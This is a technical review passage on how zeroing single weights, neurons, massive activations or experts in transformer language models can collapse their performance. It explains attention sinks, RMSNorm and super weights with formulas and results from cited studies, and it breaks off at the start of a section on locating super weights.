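# Catastrophic single-component ablations in transformers and how they change with model size

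## Removing one part of a language model and measuring the damage

An ablation experiment removes one part of a trained language model and measures how much worse the model performs. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that setting a single weight to zero in Llama-7B, which has roughly seven billion weights, made the model output gibberish. Setting 7,000 other large weights to zero, some of them larger than that one, barely changed its performance.

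Engineers run such experiments to learn which weights they can delete or round off to make models smaller and cheaper. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how a model arrives at its output, use ablation to learn what a part does. If a model stops adding correctly once a part is removed, that part is presumably involved in addition. Removing any one small part usually does little damage, but in many model families researchers have found rare parts whose removal ruins the model's output on all text.

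### The parts of a transformer

Almost all large language models are decoder transformers, which predict text one token at a time. A token is a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. For example, *TinyLlama* (2024) describes a small open model that uses the Llama design and has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 22 layers, and a vector of 2,048 numbers for each token.

That vector starts out as an entry in a lookup table. Each layer then adds to it without overwriting it, first through an attention block and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream, and each of its coordinates a channel. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, infer from this additive structure that the output of any component can influence every later one, including those many layers away. A number that layer 2 adds is still there at layer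 20 unless something in between cancels it.

A block does not take the raw stream as its input. A normalisation step first rescales the vector, so that a layer with stream $h$ computes

$$h \leftarrow h + \text{Block}(\text{RMSNorm}(h)), \qquad \text{RMSNorm}(h)_j = \gamma_j \, \frac{h_j}{\sqrt{(h_1^2 + h_2^2 + \dots + h_d^2)/d + \epsilon}}$$

once for attention and once for the MLP. Here $d$ is the number of channels, $h_j$ is the value in channel $j$, $\gamma_j$ is a learned gain for that channel, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. *LLaMA* (2023), the paper that introduced Llama-7B, puts this step in front of every block, and *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that most recent models use RMSNorm. All channels share one denominator, so a single huge channel shrinks the rest. With four channels at (1, 1, 1, 1) and gains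 of 1, RMSNorm changes nothing. At (100, 1, 1, 1) the denominator is about 50, and the three small channels come out at 0.02.

Attention is where information moves between tokens. An attention block consists of heads that work in parallel, 32 per layer in TinyLlama. From each token's normalised vector a head computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It then compares the token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and returns a weighted average of their values. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, give the standard formula:

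$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, so the weights are always positive and always sum to one.

An MLP block treats each token separately. In Llama-style models it has three matrices. The gate and up projections each expand the 2,048 channels to 5,632 numbers, and the block multiplies the two results together, after passing the gate's half through a smooth nonlinearity called Swish. The products are the block's neurons. The down-projection then converts them back into 2,048 numbers and adds these to the stream:

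$$a = \text{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x), \qquad y_j = \sum_k W_{jk}\, a_k$$

Here $x$ is the token's normalised vector, and $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. Each weight $W_{jk}$ of the down-projection links one neuron $k$ to one channel $j$. Zeroing it removes one of the 5,632 terms in that channel's sum at every token. The fatal weight in Llama-7B is a down-projection weight. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into one score per vocabulary token, called a logit, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

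### What counts as one part

Researchers have removed units of very different sizes, and the word "component" covers all of them.

| Unit | What its removal takes away | Number in TinyLlama |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | One term of one sum, at every token | About 1.1 billion |
| Activation at one token | One number, at one position in one text | Depends on the text |
| Neuron | One MLP activation at every token, with all it adds to the stream | 123,904 |
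| Channel | One coordinate of the stream, at one layer or at all of them | 2,048 |
| Head | 64 numbers per token | 704 |
| Expert | One of several alternative MLPs within a layer | None |
| Block | Everything an attention or MLP block adds | 44 |

*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* removes whole experts, which exist only in mixture-of-experts models. These models replace a layer's single MLP with many MLPs, called experts, and send each token through a few of them.

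Ablating single neurons is a much finer-grained experiment than ablating single heads or MLP blocks. The models that Li and Subramani studied have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. They define a neuron as an activation just before the down-projection, and the table uses the same definition. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) use the word more loosely in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, applying it to the gate, up and down projections. A "neuron" in the down-projection is then most plausibly one coordinate of that matrix's output, which would make it a contribution to a channel rather than a neuron in Li and Subramani's sense.

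Results described as "one component destroys the model" often involve changing several numbers. Yu and colleagues found a single fatal weight in Llama-7B, but they list two for Llama-13B and six for the small model Phi-3-mini. Qin and colleagues removed between 3 and 45 neurons at once, depending on the model. Even silencing a single neuron throughout a 1,000-token text changes 1,000 activations. The results are still odd given how many parts the models have, but claims about "one neuron" and "one weight" may therefore involve different kinds of failure.

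### Zero-, mean- and resample-ablation

To ablate a component of a running model, an experimenter has to replace its activation with some other value, because the next computation requires an input there. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) formally defines the three common choices. If $A(x)$ is the component's value on input $x$, zero-ablation replaces it with 0, mean-ablation with the average of $A$ over many inputs, and resample-ablation with $A(x')$ for another input $x'$ drawn at random. All three discard what the component computed about $x$.

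Suppose an activation takes the values 9, 10, 11 and 10 on four inputs, and a later component subtracts 10 before using it. On the input with value 11, the later component normally receives +1. Mean-ablation replaces the 11 with the mean, 10, so the component receives 0, which removes the signal and changes nothing else. Resample-ablation might replace it with the 9 from another input, so the component receives −1, which is misleading but within the normal range. Zero-ablation replaces it with 0, so the component receives −10, a value that never occurred in training.

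Zero-ablation is therefore a harsh choice when a component's normal value is far from zero, and how important the component appears can then depend on the ablation method. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that a pruned model had to keep more of its components to perform well with zero-ablation than with mean-ablation. The choice hardly arises for weights. A weight has the same value on every input, so replacing it with its mean would change nothing, and experimenters set it to zero instead.

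### Perplexity and the damage score

The usual measure of damage is perplexity. A model gives each token of a text a probability, based on the tokens before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

The average inside the bracket is the loss, in units called nats. A perplexity of 10 means that the model gives the correct token a probability of one in ten, in the geometric mean. Qin and colleagues turn perplexity into a score for the damage:

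$$\Delta = \log_{10}\frac{\text{PPL after removal}}{\text{PPL before removal}}$$

Each unit of Δ is a tenfold rise in perplexity, or 2.3 extra nats per token. Llama-7B has a perplexity of 5.67 on WikiText-2, a standard set of Wikipedia text. Removing its super weight raises perplexity to 1,211, so Δ is 2.33. Removing the 7,000 other weights instead raises it to 6.08, so Δ is 0.03.

An ablation is catastrophic if Δ is at least 1 on ordinary text. Qin and colleagues use the same threshold, partly because their search can fail at a higher one. With a threshold of 2, the search found no sufficient set in Qwen2.5-32B even after masking 1,000 neurons, whereas with a threshold of 1 it stopped at 45. The threshold is therefore a convention, and cases just above it deserve less weight than cases far above it.

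A model that assigns equal probability to all 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary has a perplexity of 32,000, or a loss of ln 32,000 ≈ 10.4 nats per token. Llama-7B without its super weight produces gibberish, but its loss is 7.1 nats per token, still well below that of uniform guessing.

When Qin and colleagues masked three neurons in Gemma-7B, its perplexity on WikiText-103 rose from 9.98 to 6.25 × 10²¹, a Δ of 20.8. Even rounded down to 10²¹, that perplexity is a loss of 21 × ln 10 ≈ 48 nats per token. A uniform guess over Gemma's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens would give a loss of only 12.5 nats. To reach 48, the model has to put almost all its probability on wrong tokens, and its highest logit must exceed the correct token's by an average of at least 36.

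Very high scores are therefore a poor measure of how much the model has lost. Shrinking all of the damaged Gemma-7B's logits towards zero would lower its score from 10²¹ to about 256,000 without restoring any ability. Gemma's 20.8 does not mean that it was harmed nine times as much as Llama, which scored 2.33.

Model size also affects the score. Better models start from a lower perplexity, so theirs can rise by a larger factor. Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.3-70B share a vocabulary, and Qin and colleagues measured their perplexities on WikiText-103 as 17.74 and 5.41. If both models were reduced to uniform guessing, the larger model's Δ would be about 0.5 higher, even though both would predict equally badly.

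Multiple-choice accuracy is a poor measure of the damage. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed the super weights of OLMo-7B, and perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice science questions, fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. They attribute this to the test's format, because a model that has lost the ability to write a sentence can still assign the highest probability to the correct answer out of four fixed choices.

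### What "larger" can mean

A model described as larger than another may have more parameters, channels (width), layers (depth) or training tokens. It may also belong to a later generation, with a new design and new data. Llama-7B and Llama-3-8B are nearly the same size, but Meta trained the newer one on more than ten times as much text and with a different vocabulary. These differences make it harder to test the natural expectation that larger models are sturdier because they can spread any function among more parts.

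*The Depth Delusion* (2026) disputes an older finding that a model's loss depends on its total parameter count and not on its shape, and argues that depth and width follow different scaling exponents. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) also fits separate terms for width, depth and training tokens. Both papers study loss in intact models, but the distinction between depth and width could matter at least as much in damaged ones. Extra width provides more channels to share a function, while extra depth puts more layers after the damage, which might repair it or make it worse.

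To isolate the effect of size, researchers need models that differ in little else. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built the *Pythia* suite for this kind of work. They trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens of the same data in the same order, and saved 154 checkpoints of each. Apart from the embeddings, a Pythia model has close to 12 × layers × width² parameters, so doubling the depth doubles the count and doubling the width quadruples it. Some pairs of models nearly separate the effects of depth and width. The 1.0B and 1.4B models are both 2,048 channels wide, with 16 and 24 layers. The 2.8B and 6.9B models both have 32 layers, with widths of 2,560 and 4,096.

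The control is good but incomplete. Learning rates fall as the models grow, and the 1.4B model has twice as many heads per layer as the 1.0B. All the models train on the same amount of data, so the smallest gets over 4,000 tokens per parameter and the largest gets 25. Unlike Llama, Pythia runs attention and MLP in parallel within a layer and has no gate in the MLP, so a trend within Pythia might not hold in Llama.

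Chance in training can also affect the results. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) trained nine more copies of each of five small Pythia sizes with different random seeds. Most runs agreed closely, but two of the ten at 410 million parameters had sudden spikes in loss and ended up as outliers. There are no such repeats above 410 million, so an odd result at 6.9 billion could be due to size or to chance in a single run. *Gemstones* (McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2025) has models with more varied shapes and over 4,000 checkpoints, but its largest models have only 2 billion parameters.

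Most evidence on catastrophic ablation comes from collections of models that differ in more than size. Qin and colleagues tested 21 models from five families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In the Qwen2.5 family, removing three neurons was enough to wreck both the smallest model and the largest. This is evidence against the idea that fragility simply falls with size, but it does not show whether larger models are less fragile when design, training and the method of removal are the same.

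Ablation can mislead researchers about what a component does. If a model fails at addition after losing a block, that doesn't show the block specializes in addition, because every task may need it. Li and Subramani tested for this by extracting circuits, the sets of components that matter most for a given task, and zeroing them. With one of their two extraction methods, removing a task's own circuit of heads and MLP blocks lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit; with the other method, the difference was 5.4 points. Ablation can also make useful components look unimportant. Kadem and Zheng note that when two components do the same job, removing either one alone has little effect.

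## Attention sinks and massive activations

In most large language models, many attention heads give most of their weight to the first token of a text, whatever that token is. Researchers call a token that draws attention in this way an attention sink. The same token usually carries a few massive activations, which are thousands of times larger than a typical activation. Setting two of them to zero can ruin a model's performance.

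### Why heads attend to a token with little content

The usual explanation starts with the softmax, which makes a head's attention weights sum to one, so the head cannot give every token a weight of zero. It can still add almost nothing by putting nearly all its weight on a token with a short value vector. Suppose ordinary value vectors have length 10 and the first token's has length 0.5. A head that gives the first token a weight of 0.95 and spreads the other 0.05 over ordinary tokens returns a vector of length at most 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 10 ≈ 0.98, about a tenth of the length it would return if it attended only to one ordinary token.

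Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe. Otherwise, the head attends to the BOS token, a special token that many models place before every text. In their example, the BOS token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest, so the head changes the residual stream a lot when it attends to the apostrophe and very little when it attends to the BOS token.

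Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that in Llama-3-8B, the first token also has short value vectors and short keys. A head's score for a token is the length of the query times the length of the key times the cosine of the angle between them. The first token still gets a high score because its key points much more nearly in the direction of later tokens' queries than other keys do.

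Gu and colleagues also tested the explanation by training small Llama-style models of about 60 million parameters. In some of these, each head had an extra learned key that belonged to no token, paired with a fixed value vector. They count a head as having a sink at a position that gets more than 0.3 of its attention on average. When the extra value vector was zero, 73% of heads had a sink at the extra key and none had one at the first token. When the vector had length 20, only 1.5% had a sink at the extra key, and 26% had one at the first token. Validation loss hardly changed. This is good evidence that a position attracts surplus attention because attending to it adds little to the head's output. Models with unnormalised sigmoid attention, whose weights need not sum to one, developed almost no sinks.

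Attention sinks form early in training and occur even in very small models. Gu and colleagues found them in Pythia-14M, and in their own training runs sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000. Sinks depend little on the meaning of the input. With random tokens as input, 91% of Llama-3-8B's heads had a sink at the first token, compared with 99% on natural text. A sink's position depends on the training data. When Gu and colleagues put the same fixed token second or third in every training sequence, the sink moved to that token.

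### What happens when the sink disappears

The term "attention sink" comes from work on long texts by Xiao and colleagues in 2023. Storing the keys and values of only the most recent tokens saves memory, but, as Barbero and colleagues recount, Xiao's team showed that performance holds up only if the sink tokens stay in memory too.

The damage probably comes from the softmax normalization. If the sink had a weight of 0.8, evicting it removes four fifths of the denominator, and every other weight grows fivefold. A head that was adding almost nothing now adds a large mixture of the remaining tokens. The damage would be the same even if the evicted token contained no useful information.

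Barbero and colleagues measured a similar effect in models of about 120 million parameters. One model was trained with a BOS token at the start of every sequence. Leaving that token out at test time cut the share of heads with a sink from 91% to 0.05% and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56 nats per token. Perplexity rose about 130-fold, a catastrophic ablation with a Δ of 2.1. Another model was trained without a fixed BOS token and used whichever token came first as its sink. Adding or leaving out the BOS token changed its loss by only 0.01. The harm from removing the BOS token therefore depends on how a model learned to form its sink.

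### Massive activations and outlier features

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a few activations in the residual stream of trained models that were far larger in magnitude than the rest. They call an activation massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same layer's output. In Llama-2-7B, one middle layer's output for one text contained about 40,000 activations. The four largest values were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, and the median was 0.2.

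These values always appear in the same few channels, which are 1415 and 2533 in Llama-2-7B and 2100 and 4743 in Llama-2-13B. The tokens where they appear vary more between models. Llama-2-13B has massive activations only at the first token, while Llama-2-7B also has them at the first period or newline. Mixtral-8x7B has them at the first token, at delimiters, and at some words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of".

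Massive activations are easy to confuse with outlier features, which engineers who compress models had already described. An outlier feature is a whole channel that is large at many tokens. A massive activation is a far larger value at one or a few tokens, in a channel that is unremarkable at most others. Sun, Chen and colleagues used an existing definition of outlier features, which requires magnitudes above 6 at more than 6% of tokens and in more than 25% of layers, on at least 91 of 100 texts. By this definition, Llama-2-7B has 10 outlier features and Llama-2-13B has 25, and none of these channels has massive activations.

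The thresholds are less suitable for small models. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, note that small models show the same pattern at lower values, so they take the largest channel at the sink token instead. They also compared training runs of Pythia-410M that differed only in random seed. The three largest channels were 357, 130 and 966 in one run, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in a third. In the run they followed most closely, the three channels that ended up largest held the top three ranks from about step 4,000 of 143,000. Chance seems to determine which channels become massive, though they are fixed after training.

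### From one MLP block to a sink

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced massive activations through Llama and Qwen models and found that one or two early MLP blocks write huge values into the fixed channels. The middle blocks typically add only a hundredth to a thousandth as much to those channels, so the residual stream carries the values almost unchanged through nearly the whole model. Near the end, one or a few blocks cancel them by writing values of about the same size and opposite sign. In Llama-2-7B, the MLP block of layer 2 writes the values and the MLP block of layer 31 cancels them.

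The early MLP block reacts to the first token because of its position. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight on itself is 1 in every head. An attention block therefore applies the same linear map to the first token in every text, and this map pushes the token towards the direction that the MLP block responds to. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried each of Llama-2-7B's 32,000 vocabulary items in the first position, and 31,887 produced massive activations. The exceptions were mostly rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed during training.

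The process differs for periods and newlines, which attend mainly to themselves in the early layers, much as a first token does. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* likewise reports that initial and later tokens follow different computational paths.

When a text consists of one token repeated many times, every position averages over identical values, so every token ends up in the same state as the first. Gu and colleagues showed that all the tokens then have massive activations. Attention spreads over all of them, and the share of heads with a sink at the first token falls to zero in the Llama and Mistral models they tested.

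Normalisation is the next step. Llama-2-7B has 4,096 channels, and at the first token two of them hold values of about 2,600 and −1,500. The other channels are too small to matter to the root-mean-square:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2600^2 + 1500^2}{4096}} \approx 47$$

RMSNorm divides every channel by 47. Before the learned gains are applied, this reduces the two massive activations to about 55 and −32, and an ordinary entry of 0.2 to about 0.004. In a token whose entries were all around 0.2, the same entry would be near 1 after normalization, so the division here removes almost everything that distinguished this token from any other.

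The remaining vector is sparse, with two large entries in a nearly fixed ratio. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found cosine similarities close to 1 between different tokens with massive activations in Llama-2-7B after the early MLP block. Each head computes its key and value for such a token from this sparse vector, so both are nearly constant too. Leaving out the gains again, the key is about 55 times one row of the key matrix minus 32 times another.

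A head can now learn queries that match this constant key. In Llama-2-7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues saw attention concentrate on these tokens from layer 3 onwards, immediately after the massive activations appear. Scores between ordinary tokens were mostly negative, while those for the sink tokens were slightly positive. Because softmax exponentiates the scores, this difference is enough to concentrate attention on the sink. For example, if 1,000 ordinary tokens each score −8 and the sink scores 1, the sink gets 89% of the attention. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in heads without a sink, the queries lie no closer to the constant key than to the other keys.

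Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, describe a similar sequence in Qwen3-4B, where massive activations arise in layer 7 and sinks begin in layer 8. They attribute more of the effect to the normalisation step before the MLP block. In layer 7, the first token's representation is concentrated in channels with large learned gains, so RMSNorm enlarges it relative to other tokens, and the MLP block then amplifies it much further. Qwen3-4B has no BOS token, so a special embedding cannot be the cause.

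### The trigger in Llama-3.2-1B

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, looked for what triggers the early MLP block, which is in the second layer of Llama-3.2-1B. They fed the model short sequences of random tokens and examined the block's normalised input. In one sequence, channel 894 was 8.8 at the first token, where every other channel was below 2 in magnitude. At the four later tokens, channel 894 was between −0.8 and 1.0.

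To test whether this channel matters by itself, they gave the block random vectors unrelated to any text. The output contained massive activations when they swapped a vector's largest value into channel 894, but not when they swapped it into channel 0 or 1742. Larger values in channel 894 also produced larger outputs, from around 40 up to around 400.

They then proved that for any gated MLP block, the output grows with the square of a single input channel once that channel is large enough. Let $v$ be the channel's value, and let $g_k$ and $u_k$ be the weights that connect it to neuron $k$ in the gate and up projections. As $v$ grows, the other input channels stop mattering. The gate's half of neuron $k$ approaches $v g_k$ if $g_k$ is positive and becomes negligible if $g_k$ is negative, because Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and sends large negative ones to zero. The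 up half approaches $v u_k$. The neuron multiplies the two, which gives $v^2 g_k u_k$, and the down-projection then multiplies this by the neuron's column $D_k$:

$$y = v^2 \sum_{k:\; g_k > 0} g_k u_k \, D_k + o(v^2)$$

The last term stands for everything that grows more slowly than $v^2$. If $v$ is large and negative, the same result holds with the neurons whose $g_k$ is negative.

The weights concentrate the output in two or three channels, which quadratic growth alone would not do. Neuron 1417 accounts for 99.98% of the sum of squared neuron contributions to channel 894. The block's output is then almost exactly a multiple of column 1417 of the down-projection, and that column is close to zero except in the channels where the massive activations appear. Sun, Canziani and colleagues had also found a few anomalously large weights in the down-projection of Llama-2-7B, which is consistent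 with the super weights of Yu and colleagues.

Mao and colleagues found a trigger channel in all six models they examined, which range from 1 to 32 billion parameters. Llama-3.2-1B relies on a single column, while the other five each rely on two or three columns of similar shape. In Llama-2-7B, the trigger is channel 310 and the columns are 10411 and 7890. In two Qwen models and a Ministral model, the trigger channel has to be strongly negative.

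Sun, Canziani and colleagues had given a different derivation. They assumed that Swish (also called SiLU) changes its input very little at these tokens. Without the nonlinearity, output channel $j$ is a quadratic form in the normalised input $h$. They found that for the massive channels a single direction $s$ dominates this form, so that

$$y_j \approx h^\top S_j h \approx \lambda_j (s^\top h)^2$$

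where $S_j$ is a matrix built from the block's weights and $\lambda_j$ is its largest eigenvalue. The massive channels share nearly the same $s$, which explains why they all become large together and keep a fixed ratio.

Mao and colleagues tested the assumption by comparing the gate's values before and after Swish. If Swish changed nothing, the cosine similarity and the ratio of lengths would both be 1. In Llama-2-7B they were 0.97 and 0.81, which they accept as close enough. In Llama-3.2-1B they were 0.86 and 0.62, and in Qwen2.5-1.5B only 0.23 and 0.16. They conclude that the assumption holds for one of their six models.

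The objection is sound, but the two accounts are closer than it implies. Sun, Canziani and colleagues derived their account for Llama-2-7B and expected details to differ in other models. The comparison also covers all of a block's neurons, most of which contribute little to the massive activations. In the theorem of Mao and colleagues, the neurons that do contribute have large gate values of the right sign, and Swish does leave those values nearly unchanged. In both accounts, the output grows with the square of the input along one direction. Mao and colleagues add that this direction is close to a single channel, and that neurons whose gate values have the wrong sign do not contribute.

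A further experiment suggests that the single-channel account is incomplete. In ten ordinary sentences, Mao and colleagues overwrote channel 894 at the first token only and measured that token's share of attention in the next layer, which was normally 0.89. When they set the channel to −7.5 or below, the share fell to 0.46 and the massive activations disappeared. But the share stayed near 0.89 for every value from −2.5 upwards, a range that includes the values ordinary tokens have. Something else about the first token must be enough to keep it a sink when channel 894 has an ordinary value. The 0.46 is also hard to interpret, because the measure includes the first token's attention to itself, which is always 1. Even attention would give 0.46 in a five-token text and 0.29 in a ten-token text.

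### Setting massive activations to zero or to their mean

Sun, Chen and colleagues changed the massive activations in Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B at the layer where these activations first appear, and let the rest of the computation run as usual. This meant editing at most four numbers per text in the 7B model and two in the 13B model. They measured perplexity on WikiText and average accuracy on five multiple-choice or yes/no tests.

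| Massive activations | Llama-2-7B perplexity | Llama-2-7B accuracy | Llama-2-13B perplexity | Llama-2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing gives a Δ of 3.07 for Llama-2-13B. The infinite value for Llama-2-7B probably reflects the number format, since 16-bit arithmetic turns anything above 65,504 into infinity. It does not show that the smaller model was damaged more. Guessing would score about 40% on these five tests, so neither model did better than chance. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm.

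Replacing the massive activations with their means, taken over 100 other texts, had almost no effect. Their values vary little anyway; the largest in Llama-2-7B averages 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. The model therefore depends on these activations being large, but they carry almost no information about the text. A researcher who used only zero-ablation would conclude that these two to four activations seem to matter more than anything else in the model, while mean-ablation alone would suggest that they don't matter at all.

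RMSNorm helps explain why setting the first token's two massive activations to zero is so harmful. Without them, the token's root-mean-square falls from 47 to well below 1, so its ordinary entries come out of normalisation more than a hundred times larger than in the intact model. In every later layer, the token's key then no longer matches the heads' queries, and its value vector is full of content those heads never received from it in training.

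### What sinks and massive activations are for

Sun, Chen and colleagues think massive activations act as biases, constants that a layer adds regardless of its input. They split the output of an attention block in Llama-2-7B into the part from the sink tokens and the part from all other tokens. The part from the sink tokens was nearly identical at every token and similar across texts. They then trained a small GPT-2 model with an explicit learned key and value in each head. It performed as well as the standard model and developed no massive activations.

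Gu and colleagues found that adding an extra key with a value vector of zero drew the sink away from the first token and prevented massive activations. Adding an extra value vector without a key did not move the sink. Heads apparently need somewhere to put their attention more than they need a constant to add to their output.

#### Limiting the mixing of tokens

Barbero and colleagues give a different reason for heads to be inactive. Every attention layer averages information across tokens, and in a deep model repeated averaging can make the tokens' vectors too similar to tell apart. They derive an upper bound on how much a small change to one token can affect another token at the last layer. To calculate the bound, they multiply the attention weights along each path between the two tokens through the layers, then add up the products for all the paths. Attention that goes to the sink does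 not pass changes between ordinary tokens.

They tested this in Gemma 7B by changing one word of a text, such as "greatest" to "best", and following the difference through the layers. The difference spread much further when they removed the BOS token. This fits their account, but it is weak evidence if Gemma depends on the BOS token as heavily as their small model did. Removing the token would then damage the whole computation, and the spreading could be just one of many effects.

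The account predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. With a strict threshold of 0.8 of a head's attention, 46% of heads were sinks in Llama-3.1-8B, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. Gu and colleagues compared five model families at a looser threshold of 0.3 and saw a clear increase with size only in Pythia. These results are compatible because almost every head of Llama-3-8B already counts as a sink at 0.3. The Llama-3.1 models also differ in depth, width and number of heads, so the comparison cannot show which of these matters.

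Evidence conflicts on whether training on longer texts produces more attention sinks. Barbero and colleagues trained 120-million-parameter models on different context lengths and found almost no sinks at 128 tokens and many more at longer lengths. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models and found that the share of sink heads hardly depended on the maximum length, at 42% for 256 tokens and 46% for 4,096. When they computed the training loss only at positions beyond 1,024, so that the model was never trained to predict from short contexts, the share fell to 13%. With only positions beyond 2,048, it fell to 1.2%. If sinks mainly prevented too much mixing, they should matter most in long contexts. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suggest instead that sinks let some heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough for the prediction.

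#### Reducing gradients during training

Neither account explains why the activations have to be so large. After RMSNorm, a token with values of 26,000 and −15,000 would look almost the same to the next block as one with 2,600 and −1,500. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look for the reason in training, where an algorithm works backwards through the model to compute gradients, which tell it how to adjust each weight. If token $t$ gives token $s$ an attention weight of $a_{ts}$, the gradient at the value vector of $s$ is

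$$\nabla_{v_s} = \sum_{t \ge s} a_{ts}\, g_t$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient at the head's output for token $t$. The weights that carry information forward from the sink also carry gradients back to it, from every later token at once. In the models that Chen and colleagues measured, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31 tokens.

RMSNorm can reduce the gradients at the sink. It divides its input by the input's root-mean-square, which shrinks the gradient passing back through it by the same factor. A token with a root-mean-square of 47 passes back about a hundredth of the gradient it would at 0.5. On this account, training makes the activations at the sink large because that limits the gradients there.

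Chen and colleagues tested the idea by weakening those gradients in a different way. They trained models with V-scale, a modification that shrinks short value vectors and the gradients that flow through them. In a 0.3-billion-parameter model, the typical excess of the first token's gradient fell from 40 times to 5.6 times. The massive activations became much smaller, but the sinks remained. Because V-scale also alters the forward computation, they trained another version that changed only the gradients. The results were much the same, which makes these experiments the most direct evidence for any of the accounts. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that adding gates to attention in Pythia-410M also reduced the gradient excess and the massive activations. However, the gates weakened the sinks too, so this result separates cause from effect less cleanly.

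McClendon and colleagues partly confirm this account. When they deleted large channels of the sink token one at a time, the gradient changed in inverse proportion to the token's root-mean-square, as the theory predicts. But deleting the largest channel changed the root-mean-square by only about 5% and had no other special effect. Their models were trained only briefly and had many fairly large channels, whereas in Llama-2-7B, deleting the larger of the two massive activations would reduce the root-mean-square from 47 to about 23.

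They also point out that the theory sets a minimum size for the activations but no maximum. In their experiments, the peak size was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the strength of weight decay, a routine part of training that keeps shrinking all weights slightly. Sun, Canziani and colleagues similarly found that without weight decay, their model's largest activation was 12,275 instead of 3,818, and its perplexity was slightly worse. The exact size of a massive activation therefore has little to do with how well the model works.

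Removing massive activations from a trained model is so destructive because its heads have learned to rely on the constant key and value that these activations produce. The gradient account addresses how massive activations arise, but it does not explain this damage, because a model computes no gradients while generating text.

### Sinks without massive activations, and the reverse

The experiments on Llama-3.2-1B suggest that massive activations produce the sinks in a trained model. Shi and colleagues conclude the same from Qwen3-4B, whose sinks they weakened by masking some channels of the attention input. However, models trained under other conditions can have massive activations without sinks, or the reverse.

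Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained several versions of their 7-billion-parameter model, changing one thing at a time. The standard version had sinks in 46% of heads and a largest activation of 3,818. A version that also normalised each block's output had sinks in 45% of heads, but its largest activation was 520. Replacing RMSNorm with a function that squashes each channel separately gave sinks in 61% of heads and a largest activation of 153. Neither change worsened perplexity. The model trained only on positions beyond 1,024 had few sinks but a largest activation of 38,470.

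These results show that a sink does not always need a massive activation. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* proposes that sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations limit mixing between the sink token and the rest. Normalisation shrinks the sink token's own content to almost nothing, which keeps that content from spreading to every token that attends to it. In support, the paper reports an experiment without massive activations in which removing the sink token's value vector was enough to restore the sinks.

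## Super weights and super experts

In Llama-7B, a single weight in the down-projection of an early MLP block produces about three quarters of the model's massive activation, and zeroing that weight ruins the model. Yu and colleagues, who reported the finding in November 2024, call this weight a super weight. The counterparts in mixture-of-experts models are super experts, a handful of experts that produce the massive activations. Removing them damages the model far more than removing other experts.

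### Finding a super weight in one forward pass

A channel of the down-projection's output becomes enormous if one neuron $k$ has a very large value $a_k$ and the weight $W_{jk}$ that links it to channel $j$ is also large. The other terms in the channel's sum, 11,007 of them in Llama-7B, then hardly matter:

$$y_j = \sum_{i} W_{ji}\,a_i \approx W_{jk}\,a_k$$

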